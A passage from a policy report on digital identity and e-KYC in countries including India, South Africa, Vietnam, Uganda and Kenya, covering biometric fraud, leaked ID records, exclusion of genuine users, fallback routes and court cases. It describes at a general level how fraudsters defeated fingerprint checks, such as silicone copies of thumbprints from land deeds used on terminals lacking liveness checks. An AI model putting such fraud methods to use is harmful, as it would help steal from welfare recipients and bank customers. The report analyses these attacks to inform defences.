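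Face checks also do not prevent fraud by insiders, and a check that staff can bypass protects mainly against outsiders. In July 2026 SASSA dismissed four officials at one office for manipulating the grants system with outside syndicates in a R33 million fraud (SAnews' *SASSA dismisses four officials over R33 million social grants fraud* (2026)). A few weeks earlier its chief executive, Themba Matlou, had threatened to dismiss officials who bypassed the biometric check to approve fraudulent applications, according to The Witness' *Sassa to sack officials caught bypassing biometric grant system* (2026).

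### Who pays, who finds out, and what the company receives

| | Brazil | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a lookup | The state for gov.br logins; customers for Serpro's matching | Companies, which used to buy credits in advance | Companies, at R10 in real time; public bodies pay nothing |
| Whether the person learns of it | They start the login themselves, but may not notice a thief's | Usually, through a consent request | Not by default; the draft rules rely on logs and access requests |
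| What comes back | An account level, or a similarity score from Serpro | The details the holder agrees to share | A match result or information from the record |

Critics of South Africa's price overlooked that it makes bulk harvesting expensive. Running a million stolen ID numbers through the live service cost R150,000 before July 2025 and now costs R10 million. A dishonest official at a public body still pays nothing, so guarding against misuse there depends on someone reading the logs.

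Services that rely on Brazil's account levels have the least personal data to leak, because they can use the government's face check without keeping a copy of the face. But they are also exposed to the government's mistakes. If a thief takes over a gold account, every service that trusts the account will accept the thief, and none will have its own picture to compare. A company that receives the data itself, as in Nigeria, can run further checks but could also leak the data.

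Nigeria's consent request is the feature that Brazil and South Africa could copy most cheaply. South Africa already texts grant recipients a link to their face check, and could also text people when a lender looks them up. A text costs much less than R10 and would reach the person with the most reason to object to the loan, but it would have to go to a number that had been on record for some time.

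## Data breaches and the reuse of leaked identity records

Nigeria's consent requests and South Africa's lookup fees limit what people can take out of a register today, but they don't affect copies already in circulation. Those copies come from hacked databases, government websites that carelessly exposed records, dishonest staff, and companies that photographed ID cards years ago.

### What each kind of record is worth to a thief

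An ID number and a date of birth let a criminal claim an identity, which is the first step of a remote check, and sometimes a thief needs little more. In July 2026 Delhi police arrested a man over loans totalling about 16 million rupees taken out in the names of around 50 people, according to The Pioneer's *Man held in Rs 1.6 crore loan fraud racket* (2026). Police say his gang had the victims' Aadhaar and tax numbers, changed the phone numbers linked to their Aadhaar records, and applied to private finance companies for the loans. One victim learned of his 450,000-rupee loan from a debt collector. Police did not explain how the gang changed the phone numbers or where it got the victims' details.

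Fraudsters can make a deepfake from a photograph of someone's face, but a leaked photograph matters mainly for the personal details attached to it. The Ahmedabad gang allegedly had to compile each victim's details from several sources, whereas a leak from an identity database can supply the face, ID number, birth date and address in a single record.

Videos of people's faces are even more useful to fraudsters than leaked ID records. Many Vietnamese loan apps make borrowers submit ID photos and verification videos. The cybersecurity expert Ngo Minh Hieu told SGGP that hackers probably steal some of these and that some app owners sell them. He thinks the two main sources of the face videos on Vietnamese forums are these apps and people who sell videos of themselves.

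A thief with a fingerprint image can make a physical copy of the finger, without any AI.

### Why nobody can reissue a face

A bank that loses its customers' passwords can cancel them all overnight, which makes the stolen list worthless, but a person's face can't be replaced. A stolen photograph of a 25-year-old may keep matching her for a decade or more, until she has aged enough for the face-match score to fall below the system's threshold. After a leak, the ID system's operator has to assume that criminals have the face images and rely on the liveness check, the signed chip and the phone to stop them.

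A stored template, the list of numbers used in a face match, is less dangerous than a photograph because it works only with the software that made it. A thief can't animate it directly, although researchers with access to the software have rebuilt recognisable faces from templates.

An operator can also make templates replaceable. Each template can be pictured as an arrow, and the operator can turn all the arrows by the same secret rotation. The angles between them stay the same, so two templates from the same person that scored 0.8 before the rotation still score 0.8. A stolen arrow is useless in a system with a different rotation, and the operator can choose a new rotation after a breach. This protection fails if the thief also steals the rotation or the original photographs.

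Registers usually keep photographs to print cards and to make new templates when they change software. Biometric Update's *El Salvador data breach includes selfies and ID numbers* notes that encrypting such photographs is a basic requirement. Encryption protects them if a disk is stolen, but not from someone with a valid login, because the system decrypts the photographs for that person.

### The Karnataka fingerprint thefts

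The best-documented case of leaked biometrics being used to steal money began with property deeds in the southern Indian state of Karnataka. People who register property in India give their thumbprints. In 2023, Karnataka's land registration portal, Kaveri 2.0, held deeds that showed both their thumbprints and their Aadhaar numbers.

Police said dishonest agents with accounts on the portal downloaded deeds and sold each person's thumbprint and Aadhaar number for at least 5,000 rupees (about $60), according to South First's *Bengaluru cops clamp down on cybercrime using biometrics from land records*. The buyers copied the prints onto silicone rubber.

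The thieves then withdrew money through the Aadhaar-enabled payment system (AePS), which required only the name of the bank, the Aadhaar number and a matching fingerprint. They operated the payment machines themselves, in other states, so no honest shopkeeper could notice that the fingerprints were rubber.

One victim, Ramanjinappa, had registered about a third of an acre of land near Bengaluru on 8 May 2023. When he reported the theft, investigators asked whether he had recently registered any property, according to South First's *‘Aadhaar-enabled’ cheating*. The system allowed withdrawals of up to 10,000 rupees at a time and 25,000 a day.

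The reported price seems high. Losses are usually 5,000 to 6,000 rupees per case, according to *Frauds—the Achilles’ heel of AePS transactions?* (2025), a report by the consultancy MicroSave. A buyer who paid 5,000 rupees for a set would barely break even on a typical case, so the gangs may have expected to take more from people who had just bought or sold land.

Police in Mangaluru recorded ten thefts from people who had registered property within the same six months of 2023. They arrested three men from the state of Bihar, according to Udayavani's *Theft from accounts of property registrants in Mangaluru*. The city's police commissioner told Udayavani that three or four teams from Bihar had taken biometric data from several states' websites. A researcher found a flaw in the access controls of West Bengal's property website. Officials said they fixed it on 27 September 2023, according to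 Biometric Update's *India pushes liveness detection to biometric devices to cut payments fraud*.

### Why the missing liveness check mattered

A fingerprint scanner can send a picture of the print or a list of its minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. A good rubber copy has the same minutiae as the real finger, so software that receives only the list can't tell them apart. A picture also shows surface texture, which trained software can check for signs of a fake.

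UIDAI began to require a new fingerprint check in February 2023 and announced that it was "fully functional", according to the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI rolls out new security mechanism for robust fingerprint based Aadhaar authentication* (2023). In March a minister told parliament that the check would stop any attempt with a fake finger, although a few organisations had asked for more time (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *New Security Mechanism for Aadhaar Based Fingerprint Authentication* (2023)). Neither statement included the rate at which the check misses fake fingerprints.

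Ramanjinappa registered his land nearly seven weeks after the minister's answer. The Hindu traced the Karnataka frauds to fingerprint checks that lacked liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *Missing fingerprint liveness detection opens the door for Aadhaar spoofing attacks*. In October, UIDAI was still sending the software update to scanners.

A few terminals without the liveness check were enough because the thieves could choose which terminal to use. If 95 percent of terminals had the check, a gang with its own terminal could use one of the other 5 percent and still reach any account open to AePS. The check protects customers only if every terminal has it or the central system refuses requests from terminals without it.

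### What UIDAI and others changed

UIDAI also replaced the scanners. The older L0 type relies on the connected computer for encryption and offers minimal protection against fakes, according to UIDAI's *Biometric Devices*. The newer L1 type encrypts data in a secure chip. Since 2025, L1 scanners have also rejected fake fingers on the device, before a request goes to UIDAI.

The replacement was slow. By January 2023, UIDAI was writing to its partners about retiring L0 scanners (*Phase out of existing fingerprint L0 Registered Devices from Aadhaar authentication ecosystem*, 2023), but it kept approving new ones until October 2024. It then moved the final deadline from March to June 2025 (*Phase out of existing L0 fingerprint registered devices from Aadhaar authentication ecosystem*, 2025). UIDAI now reports that the move to L1 is complete.

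The payments corporation that runs AePS capped withdrawals at 50,000 rupees a month and told banks to let customers turn the service on or off, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024). The cap limits each victim's monthly loss, but a poor household could still lose all its savings.

Karnataka restricted access to the deeds, and in January 2024 a police officer told ETV Bharat that cases had fallen significantly as a result. Liveness detection was spreading during the same months, so the police figures can't separate the two effects. The state also planned to hide the first eight digits of Aadhaar numbers on registration documents, although police said offices had ignored an earlier order to do this. Masking helps only if thieves can't find the full numbers elsewhere, and other leaks have contained millions of them.

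Nobody knows how many AePS thefts involved copied fingerprints. The Home Ministry told parliament in July 2024 that people had reported around 29,000 AePS frauds, but gave no separate count for cloned biometrics. MicroSave attributes about 11 percent of the 1.13 million financial cyber frauds in 2023 to AePS, or roughly 124,000. Both counts may include simpler tricks, such as an agent telling a customer that a withdrawal failed and then running it again.

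Better scanners also don't stop thieves who collect biometrics directly from victims. Rediff's *Fake Health Camps Used For Aadhaar-eSIM Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that Delhi police arrested two men in October 2026 who were accused of collecting villagers' Aadhaar and biometric details at fake health camps. Police say the men used the details to activate more than 3,000 e-SIMs, which police linked to frauds worth 26.4 million rupees. If the men ran the SIM checks at the camps, the villagers' real fingers would have passed a liveness check.

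### Leaks from the register and leaks from its users

Governments often respond to a leak by saying that nobody broke into the register. India's IT minister told parliament in February 2018 that no breach of the central Aadhaar database had been reported (Governance Now's *No data breach from UIDAI’s data repository* (2018)). The government gave a similar answer in 2024, when members asked about Aadhaar data on the dark web (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Leakage of Aadhaar Data on Dark Web* (2024)), and again in December 2025 (Press Information Bureau (2025)).

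This may well be true, but it would not have helped Ramanjinappa, whose thumbprint came from a land registry. India's ban on keeping biometric data from Aadhaar checks does not cover thumbprints on deeds.

Data can also leak from a register through a valid login. In January 2018 the Tribune journalist Rachna Khaira reported that anyone could buy access to the details of more than 1 billion Aadhaar holders in ten minutes for 500 rupees. A UIDAI official filed a police complaint against her, according to Newslaundry's *Govt denies Aadhaar database breach, refuses to withdraw FIR against journalist* (2018). In Argentina, someone used a health ministry login to pull people's ID photos from the national register.

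| Leak | Where the data got out | Records | Faces or fingerprints | What the state confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, January 2018 | Register, through logins for sale | Over 1 billion within reach | Face photos | Denied any leak from the register |
| Argentina, October 2021 | Register, through a health ministry login | Hacker claimed the whole population; ministry found 19 lookups | Face photos | Misuse of the login, but no breach of the database |
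| Karnataka, 2023 | State land records | Unknown | Thumbprints | Police confirmed the thefts |
| Bangladesh, July 2023 | Birth and death registration website | About 50 million | None reported | Yes, blamed on a weak website |
| Indonesia, July 2023 | Civil registry, according to the seller | 337 million claimed | None reported | Civil registry said the format did not match its database |
| India, October 2023 | Not established | 815 million claimed | None reported | No breach of the central register |
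| Pakistan, 2019 to 2023 | Register, through offices of the identity authority, NADRA | 2.7 million | Unclear | Yes, after an official investigation |
| El Salvador, April 2024 | Not established | Nearly 6 million, with 5.1 million photos | Face photos | No public acknowledgment |
| Nigeria, 2024 | Websites reselling identity lookups | Unknown | Unclear | Identity commission denied a breach of its database |
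| Vietnam, September 2025 | Central bank's credit information centre | 160 million claimed | None reported | Intrusion confirmed, but not the number |

The largest numbers are claims by sellers, who have a reason to exaggerate. The Indonesian and Vietnamese totals exceed those countries' populations, but that doesn't prove them false. McConvey (2026) reports in *Denmark breach exposes personal data of 8.8 million people in population register* that Denmark is investigating unauthorised access to its population register, which exposed data on about 8.8 million people. Denmark has about 6 million residents, so the register presumably also covers people who have died or moved away. The case also shows that central registers in wealthy countries can be breached.

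Copies of identity data leak more often than registers partly because there are so many copies. Suppose 600 organisations each hold identity data and each has a 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year. About six would leak in an average year, and the chance of no leaks in a year would be about 0.2 percent. A register with the same 1 percent chance would leak once a century on average, though a single leak could expose everyone at once.

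Identity-checking companies create more copies of identity records. IDScan, an American company, confirmed in September 2026 that hackers had accessed customer data on its cloud service, after a criminal marketplace advertised more than 153 million scans of US and Canadian driving licences. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's notice included an instruction to search engines not to list the page. Vietnam's banks must store their customers' recent face checks, which creates a similar target for hackers.

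### Tracing a deepfake back to a leak

Investigators have shown that criminals make deepfakes from stolen identity records, but they have not shown which breach the records came from. The fraudsters who attacked Group-IB's Indonesian client used stolen ID cards, and the ring that fooled a Southeast Asian financial company used stolen personal data, but neither published account named a database.

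El Salvador's leaked identity records would be useful for making deepfakes. They include 5,129,518 photographs, each labelled with the person's ID number, according to *Massive Dump of Hacked Salvadorean Headshots and PII*, a report by the security company Resecurity. *Salvadoran Citizens*, an entry in Have I Been Pwned's public catalogue of breaches, also lists over 5 million photos. The government had not publicly acknowledged the leak by July 2024, according to Global Voices' *Controversial hacktivists may have prompted El Salvador's censorship of Telegram* (2024).

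*The leaked personal information and photos of almost every Salvadoran* (El Salvador Perspectives, 2024) quotes Resecurity's warning that the headshots were especially valuable in an age of generative AI. The warning is a reasonable inference about what criminals could do, rather than a report of actual misuse. The files average about 28 kilobytes per person, which is small for photographs that Resecurity calls high-definition, but they are good enough for a face match because common software shrinks a face to about 112 pixels across.

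Awudu and colleagues use "deepfake-enabled breaches" in national ID programmes to mean fakes that got past a check, not leaks that supplied the faces. MicroSave lists both deepfakes and silicone thumbs as tools of AePS fraud, but the Karnataka thefts required only silicone thumbs.

Banks could test whether fraudsters are using leaked ID photos to make deepfakes by comparing the fakes they catch with those photos. An animated ID photo often keeps the hairstyle, collar and lighting of the original, so a series of fakes matching one leaked set would be strong evidence. Governments could also add invented people to the records held by each agency or credit bureau, using different names in each copy. If someone applied for a loan under one of those names, investigators would know whose copy had leaked.

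## How identity checks exclude legitimate users

Once criminals hold copies of people's faces and ID numbers, banks and welfare offices have to demand more proof from everyone, including the people whose data leaked. Some legitimate users can't supply it. They may have no ID, smartphone or signal, or their record may show the wrong birth date. Their fingerprints may have worn away, or their face may have changed since they enrolled. Software may also mistake them for fraudsters, and they may find nobody with the power to overrule it.

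Stricter defences against deepfakes make most of these problems worse:

| Why a genuine user fails | Effect of stricter deepfake defences |
|---|---|
| No ID, or an old card | Worse if the app must read a chip |
| Wrong details or an old photo on record | Worse, because the check relies on the register instead of the user's own documents |
| Worn fingerprints | Little effect, and a face check may help |
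| A changed face, or difficulty moving | Worse, because gesture tests and stricter thresholds turn away more genuine users |
| No smartphone, an old one, or no signal | Worse if the app refuses outdated phones or needs a steady connection |
| A mistaken fraud flag | Worse if software suspects any phone with several users |
| Nobody to appeal to | No direct effect, but more people need an appeal |

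Shared phones are the hardest problem to design around. Checking for many identities on one phone is among the best ways to catch a gang that injects fake video. But a village shopkeeper who helps 24 pensioners scan their faces produces the same pattern as the Indonesian loan fraud, which averaged about 24 attempts per device. A bank could exempt phones that belong to registered agents, but a gang that recruited an agent could then use the agent's phone to avoid the check.

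### The Jharkhand ration trial

The best evidence on exclusion comes from food rations, where the check is usually a fingerprint. India's public distribution system supplies subsidised grain to about 800 million people through licensed dealers. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examines what happened when the eastern state of Jharkhand required recipients to verify their identity with Aadhaar biometrics to collect their grain. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 were randomly chosen to adopt the rule early and the other 45 waited until May 2017, so comparing the two groups in early 2017 shows the rule's effect.

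The rule did not reduce leakage, the share of the government's grain that never reaches households. It slightly raised the cost of collecting rations for the average household. Households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number received about 10 percent less grain.

Leakage was about 20 percent in the areas without the rule, but fake ration cards made up at most 3 percent of the total. Dealers mostly stole by cheating genuine customers. If a dealer hands over 18 kilograms and records 20, a fingerprint check doesn't catch the theft, because the right person gave the fingerprint. The government also sent each dealer the same amount of grain even if he recorded handing out less, so he could keep the ration of anyone who failed the check.

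In July 2017 the state tried to close that gap by deducting undistributed stock from dealers' next deliveries. On paper, the average dealer in the 87 sub-districts was holding more than 7.7 tonnes, about a month's supply, but many had already disposed of some or all of it. Deliveries there fell by about 38 percent on average. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people, or 13 percent of beneficiaries, got nothing.

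Leakage fell this time. For every 100 kilograms the state withheld over four months, households received 49 kilograms less, and the other 51 came from dealers' stocks or profits. After dealers and households complained, the state suspended the policy within four months, then brought it back in August 2018. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

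Before the deductions began in July, a sympathetic dealer could give grain to a widow whose fingerprints would not scan, because the government paid for it. Afterwards, any ration missing from the digital record came out of his own supply.

Economists disagree about what the second stage shows. Muralidharan and colleagues see it as evidence that digital records can cut corruption but also exclude some legitimate users, and argue that households might have been spared if the state had started fresh instead of deducting old stock. Drèze and co-authors object in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the deductions began across the whole state at once, so the trial's random design does not cover them. In their view, the state briefly recovered grain that dealers had stolen earlier and did little to stop new theft. The policy ended too soon to show whether it would have deterred dealers in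 the long run, but the harm in its first month is clear under either interpretation.

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that had no linked Aadhaar number. Government figures for the number cancelled range from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The government called the cards fake and did not tell holders that it had cancelled them. The trial's surveys indicate that most belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than others. In September 2017, an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died after prolonged hunger. Her family's card had been cancelled.

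### Errors in Uganda's register

Uganda's national ID mostly excluded people before any scanner was involved. For *Chased Away and Left to Die*, Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues (2021) spoke to 459 people in six districts between November 2020 and May 2021. Of these, 263 were women and older people who had run into severe problems with the ID, and the rest were health workers and local officials. Because the study sought out people with problems, it is better evidence of how exclusion happens than of how often.

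A 2019 audit found that the authorities had issued 12.7 million cards, enough for 67 percent of adults. The interior minister put the total for March 2020 at 15.23 million, or 77 percent. The minister also said that the ID authority had printed 18.32 million cards, which left about 3 million undelivered. If these all belonged to living adults, delivering them would have cut the share of adults without a card from 23 percent to about 7 percent.

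In Uganda, a wrong birth date or a missing ID card could keep older people from receiving a cash grant for those over 80. One blind 88-year-old man was too young to qualify according to his card, which made him nine years younger. Up to 50,000 people over 80 had errors in their records, according to preliminary government data that officials described to the researchers. Cioffi and colleagues call this half of the age group, but it is about a quarter of their own population figure of roughly 197,000. At least 10,000 potential recipients had no card.

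Correcting an error cost at least 50,000 shillings (about $14), roughly what someone on the extreme poverty line lives on for 20 days. The man, who could not walk, also had to get to a district office.

Older people with correct cards still had to appear at a payment point, where scanners often failed to read fingerprints worn by manual labour. Officials presumed that anyone who missed three payment days in a row had died, and struck them off the list. South Africa's grants agency can draw the same inference when someone does not complete a face scan.

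In 2019, Uganda's health ministry began requiring a national ID card for public health care, including care for pregnant women. In Kayunga, health workers told a pregnant woman who was bleeding that they would not treat her without one. A 20-year-old mother said officials first refused to register her because she was too young, then asked her for 50,000 shillings.

Before the national ID was required, the grant's pilot scheme accepted any document, including a baptism card. If applicants had none, the local council chair estimated their age from well-known historical events they remembered. This was slow and depended on an honest chair, but older applicants could argue with him. Under the new system, officials told the researchers there was "no room for discretion". Still, staff at one health centre stopped insisting on the card after an incident in which they refused to treat a sick child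 without it until the child went into convulsions and angry neighbours gathered outside.

### How often face checks fail outside the laboratory

Face checks could help many of the people whom fingerprint scanners reject. Deshonnati's *कुष्ठरोगाने बोटे गेली* describes a 70-year-old man in Maharashtra who lost his fingers to leprosy and faces a biometric check for his welfare pension. UIDAI is now bringing face checks to ration shops, according to Patrika's *चेहरा दिखाइए, पहचान कराइए* (2026).

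Iris scans are another alternative, but eyes also change. In June 2026, one north Indian district introduced them at all 471 of its ration depots for older people and labourers with worn fingerprints. The newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) reports that anyone who has had a lens fitted since enrolling must update their Aadhaar record before collecting rations. This would include cataract patients, who are mostly old.

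Field evidence on face checks is much scarcer than the Jharkhand evidence on fingerprints. The laboratory tests used for certification don't show how well face checks work for a tired labourer in a dimly lit shop. South African grant recipients have complained of repeated failures, but nobody seems to have published a failure rate.

An average failure rate would also not show whether the same people fail each time. Suppose 2 percent of households fail at the ration shop each month, even after retries. If the failures are random, about 21 percent of households miss at least one month in a year (1 − 0.98¹²), and very few miss more than two. If the same 2 percent fail every month, they get no grain all year and the others have no problem. The second case is probably closer to the truth for biometrics, because worn fingers and disabilities don't heal between visits, so telling these people to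 try again does little for them.

A trial of face checks at ration shops could follow the design used in Jharkhand. If UIDAI introduced the checks in randomly chosen districts first, researchers could ask households what they received and compare the answers with the transaction records. The records alone would miss people who had given up coming to the shop.

### Vietnam's 86 million unverified accounts

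In mid-2025, Vietnamese media reported that banks would delete more than 86 million accounts from 1 September. VietnamPlus' *More than 86 million bank accounts to be terminated from September 1* gives a total of about 200 million accounts, of which 113 million personal accounts and 711,000 belonging to organisations were still valid after biometric checks. The 86 million are the accounts left over when the valid ones are subtracted from the total. A 5 percent error in the rounded total would change that figure by 10 million.

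The remaining accounts are a mix of forgotten accounts, extra accounts in one person's name, accounts opened by criminals, and accounts of genuine customers who had not yet verified their identity or could not. The central bank does not appear to have published a breakdown. A missing face scan shows only that the owner has not passed the check, although press reports described the accounts as inactive.

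Later figures suggest that many of the unverified accounts did have real owners. Vietnam News Agency's *Nationwide banking data "cleanup" boosts digital payment security* reports that banks had verified 120.9 million individual records by mid-2025, which the central bank described as all active accounts with digital access. By 26 June 2026 the number had risen by 42 million to 162.9 million. Some of the increase came from new customers, and the two counts may not use the same unit. Even so, new customers alone are unlikely to explain an increase this large in a country of about 100 million people where most adults already had an account.

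Vietnamese banks did not close 86 million accounts on 1 September. Thanh Bình reported in *More than 86 million unidentified bank accounts will be deleted* that commercial banks were expected to delete the accounts, and that some large banks had already locked or closed risky ones. But the law let banks close an account only if the owner asked or died, the organisation holding it ceased operating, or the customer broke the rules. In August 2026 the central bank was still proposing to let banks close accounts idle for three years, according to Vietstock's *SBV moves to close dormant bank accounts to curb financial fraud* (2026). At least seven banks have policies for suspending, converting or closing accounts after six months to two years without use.

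The more common penalty was losing online banking, since customers without verified biometrics have to use a counter. When banks announced another round of blocks for 1 January 2026, VietNamNet listed three affected groups: people with the old nine-digit ID card, people whose documents had expired, and people who had submitted no biometrics or whose biometrics did not match their card's chip. A mismatch could mean that a thief was using the account or that the owner's face had changed. Blocked customers kept their money, but those living hours from a branch could no longer send it by phone.

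Banks could use the date of the last transaction to identify dormant accounts, repeated ID numbers to find people with several accounts, and logs of failed attempts to find people who tried to verify and couldn't. The number of people in this last group would show how many genuine customers the policy excluded, and it should be far smaller than 86 million.

People who pass the face check can still lose business through a mistaken fraud flag. By late June 2026, 4.6 million customers had received warnings based on Vietnam's shared list of suspicious accounts, and more than 1.5 million of them had stopped or cancelled a transfer. If 1 percent of the list's 688,000 records were wrong, about 6,900 innocent account holders could lose payments this way. A wrongly listed shop owner would need to know which bank had reported her, and why, to contest the flag.

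### What impersonation costs genuine users

People lose access to their pensions when a thief collects the money, just as they do when a scan fails. Ramanjinappa in Karnataka lost money because a fingerprint scanner was too easy to fool, and the Ahmedabad businessman lost control of his phone codes because a blinking video was enough to pass an identity check. Victims of such frauds may then fail identity checks because the thief has changed their details. Stricter checks protect these people's access.

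Before biometrics, a ration shop dealer could tell a woman that no grain had arrived, record that she had collected it, and sell the grain. If he needs her fingerprint to record the sale, she has to be present when he makes the false entry. The Jharkhand trial found no overall fall in leakage from the first stage, but a system with fewer failed scans and a working connection between records and deliveries might reduce it.

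Remote checks also spare people from travelling. Uganda's grant officials required recipients to come in person, partly because the state registers so few deaths that it can't otherwise tell who is alive. Families carried frail relatives to the payment points. In one account from Nebbi, officials turned away the representative of a man too ill to travel, and the man died on the way to collect the money himself. Officials then took his fingerprints to release the payment. A relative with a smartphone could have recorded a face scan at his bedside, if the app accepted scans from someone too ill to turn his head.

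These are good reasons to offer a face check, but weaker reasons to make it the only option. In Jharkhand, at most 3 in 100 ration cards were fake, so a check that caught every fake but turned away 1 in 30 genuine cardholders would refuse about as many real households as fake ones. Drèze and co-authors report that leakage in Jharkhand had already fallen from more than 80 percent in surveys between 2001 and 2008 to about 20 percent. They credit computerised records, public audits and better awareness of entitlements, none of which required turning anybody away.

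Another reason to set a stricter threshold for online loans than for rations is that a thief can take thousands of dollars from a stranger, while a genuine applicant who fails the check can usually visit a branch.

### Fallback routes and the fraud they allow

Giving people a second way to pass an identity check helps thieves as well as genuine users. In the earlier example, a thief needed both a fake face (which passes one time in 50) and a stolen code (one in 100), so he succeeded one time in 5,000. If either is enough, he succeeds about one time in 34 (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), which is more often than if the system checked only the face. A thief can also fail the face check on purpose to reach an easier alternative.

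One-time codes are the cheapest fallback. In October 2026, the district of Kushinagar in Uttar Pradesh began letting older cardholders collect rations with a code when biometrics fail, according to the newspaper Jagran (2026). The code shows only that somebody has the phone. A grandson or dealer can read it out, and a pensioner whose number has lapsed cannot receive one. Codes are acceptable for collecting rations, but they are a poor fallback for changing the phone number that receives them.

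Letting a relative or neighbour collect benefits as a nominee helps people who are bedridden or have no phone. Uganda allowed nominees in principle, but recipients told Cioffi and colleagues that registering one was extremely difficult, and officials tended to suspect that an absent recipient had died. The suspicion has some basis, because a nominee can go on collecting after the recipient dies. A nominee can also keep a living recipient's money. Recording the nominee's fingerprint or face would at least help investigators identify who collected the money. Periodic home visits would detect unreported deaths but take up officials' time.

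Agents can take the equipment to users, so they are the best fallback for a remote village without signal, provided the device can store the check and send it later. They also have the most opportunity for fraud, as the police accounts of the Ahmedabad update kits and the fake health camps suggest. An agent who can override a failed scan is more dangerous than one who can only repeat it, so overrides should need approval from someone outside the agent's office.

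Paper documents are the oldest fallback when biometric checks fail. India's social justice ministry issued a notification on 14 October 2026 that lets people receive benefits without Aadhaar and use other documents when biometrics fail, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026). Documents can be forged, as South Africa found with its green ID books, but generative AI is much more useful for faking a picture uploaded to an app than a card that a clerk can hold and bend. Paper is therefore a safer fallback at a counter than online, and the people who need it are likely to be at a counter anyway.

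A substitute document can exclude people too. On 30 October an Indian minister said that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes, and proposed using voter IDs instead. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026), an opinion article, warns that a revision of the electoral rolls has removed about 130 million voters, many of them Muslims, women and poor people. Such revisions also remove people who have died or moved, so fewer than that are at risk of losing benefits. But someone wrongly removed could lose both their vote and their rations through one clerical decision. If schemes accepted any of several documents, people would lose benefits only if they lacked all of them.

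Fallbacks are easier to police when dealers record each use. If about 3 percent of customers at a typical shop cannot scan, a dealer with 300 cardholders should record around nine exceptions a month, and chance alone would rarely push the count above 18. An inspector could visit a dealer who records 60 and speak to the cardholders, while other dealers' exceptions are still approved the same day. The inspector should also visit a dealer who records none, since he may be sending people home.

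## Court challenges to digital ID and e-KYC

People turned away by a fingerprint scanner or face check can sometimes sue. Some lawsuits concern whether a state may require a digital ID, and others whether it must protect people's data before collecting it. A third group, the most relevant to face checks, concerns whether a check may exclude people who cannot pass it.

### Whether a state may require the ID

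India's Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar in September 2018 by four judges to one, but limited its use. The state could require it for welfare benefits and income tax, but not for bank accounts or phone numbers. The court also struck down a clause that let private companies demand it under a contract.

Supporters had argued that the Aadhaar number would stop welfare money from leaking away, according to Ifri's *Questions of Fact* (2018). The best evidence, the Jharkhand ration trial, came out after the judgment and found that biometric checks alone did not reduce leakage. During the hearings, the head of UIDAI admitted that some checks would always fail. He promised that nobody would lose a benefit as a result, because officials would enter the person in an exception register and provide the benefit anyway, according to Scroll's *100% Aadhaar authentication is not possible*. Many families in Jharkhand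 lost benefits despite this promise.

The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, objected that the government had passed the law as a money bill, a type of bill meant for taxes and spending that the upper house cannot block. Lawyers seeking a review of the judgment called this a "fraud on the Constitution", according to Biometric Update's *Indian Supreme Court considers new review of Aadhaar*. The court refused the review in January 2021, again by four to one.

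By then Parliament had restored part of what the judges struck down. Since 2019, banks and phone companies have been allowed to use Aadhaar if the customer volunteers it. The Reserve Bank of India's *Master Directions* for commercial banks require the number only from customers who want a welfare benefit or subsidy paid. In *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2025), the telecoms department told the Supreme Court of India that phone companies may not refuse someone for not having an Aadhaar number.

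The same department abolished paper forms for new phone customers from January 2024. Its digital alternatives involve a live photograph, so even customers who declined to give an Aadhaar number could not easily avoid being photographed.

Later Indian rulings have mostly followed the 2018 distinction between tax and other uses of Aadhaar. One court upheld a rule requiring share-trading accounts to be linked to Aadhaar through the holder's tax number because the rule helps curb tax evasion, according to TaxGuru's *Aadhaar PAN linkage demat accounts constitutionally valid*. But the Delhi High Court kept in place the suspension of a city order requiring disadvantaged children to supply an Aadhaar card to get a private school place, NDTV reports.

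Jamaica's Supreme Court went much further in April 2019, when three judges struck down the country's whole 2017 identification law in *Robinson v Attorney General*. The law had made enrolment compulsory and failure to enrol a crime. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes drew heavily on Chandrachud's dissent and insisted that the state prove it needed to collect so much data from everybody. The Indian majority had accepted the government's account of the benefits more readily. The schemes also differed in that India had no criminal penalty for not enrolling and had already enrolled more than a billion people, while Jamaica had barely begun. Jamaica passed a new law in 2021 that makes enrolment voluntary.

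Mexico may be the next large test. In April 2022 its Supreme Court struck down a register that would have tied every mobile number to its owner's biometrics. In July 2025 the legislature nevertheless adopted a biometric version of the CURP, the population number, as the country's compulsory identity document. Opponents have filed *amparo* suits, which people bring to protect their own constitutional rights. Under a 2024 constitutional amendment, a ruling in such a suit cannot cancel a law for everyone, so the ID could remain compulsory for all but a few hundred litigants.

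### Whether safeguards must come first

Kenya's courts have generally accepted that the state may build a register, but have objected to it starting before the necessary laws were in place. In January 2020, three High Court judges ruled on challenges to the Huduma Namba, a single number for every resident. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers, brought one of the challenges. The judges barred the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates and allowed the rest of the scheme to proceed only once the government had a comprehensive legal framework for it.

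The government issued regulations and began to roll out cards in November 2020. In October 2021 another High Court judge stopped the rollout because officials had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. Kenyan law requires this written study of the risks to people, and of how the state will reduce them, before any high-risk processing begins.

The replacement, the Maisha Namba, faced the same objection. Judges suspended it in December 2023 and again in July 2024, and each time another order let it resume within three months. Such rulings delay a scheme without ending it, and governments can satisfy them with paperwork. The objection may still be the most promising basis for a case about deepfakes. An honest impact assessment would have to estimate how often someone could use a fake face to open an account or change a record. Without deciding whether the ID itself is lawful, a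 court could send back an assessment that ignored this question.

### Whether a check may shut people out

Uganda's case concerned the people described earlier who lost health care or old-age grants because they lacked a correct ID card. In 2022 three civil society groups, two of which had worked on *Chased Away and Left to Die*, sued the government and the ID authority. They wanted officials to accept other proof of identity, as the old-age grant's pilot scheme had.

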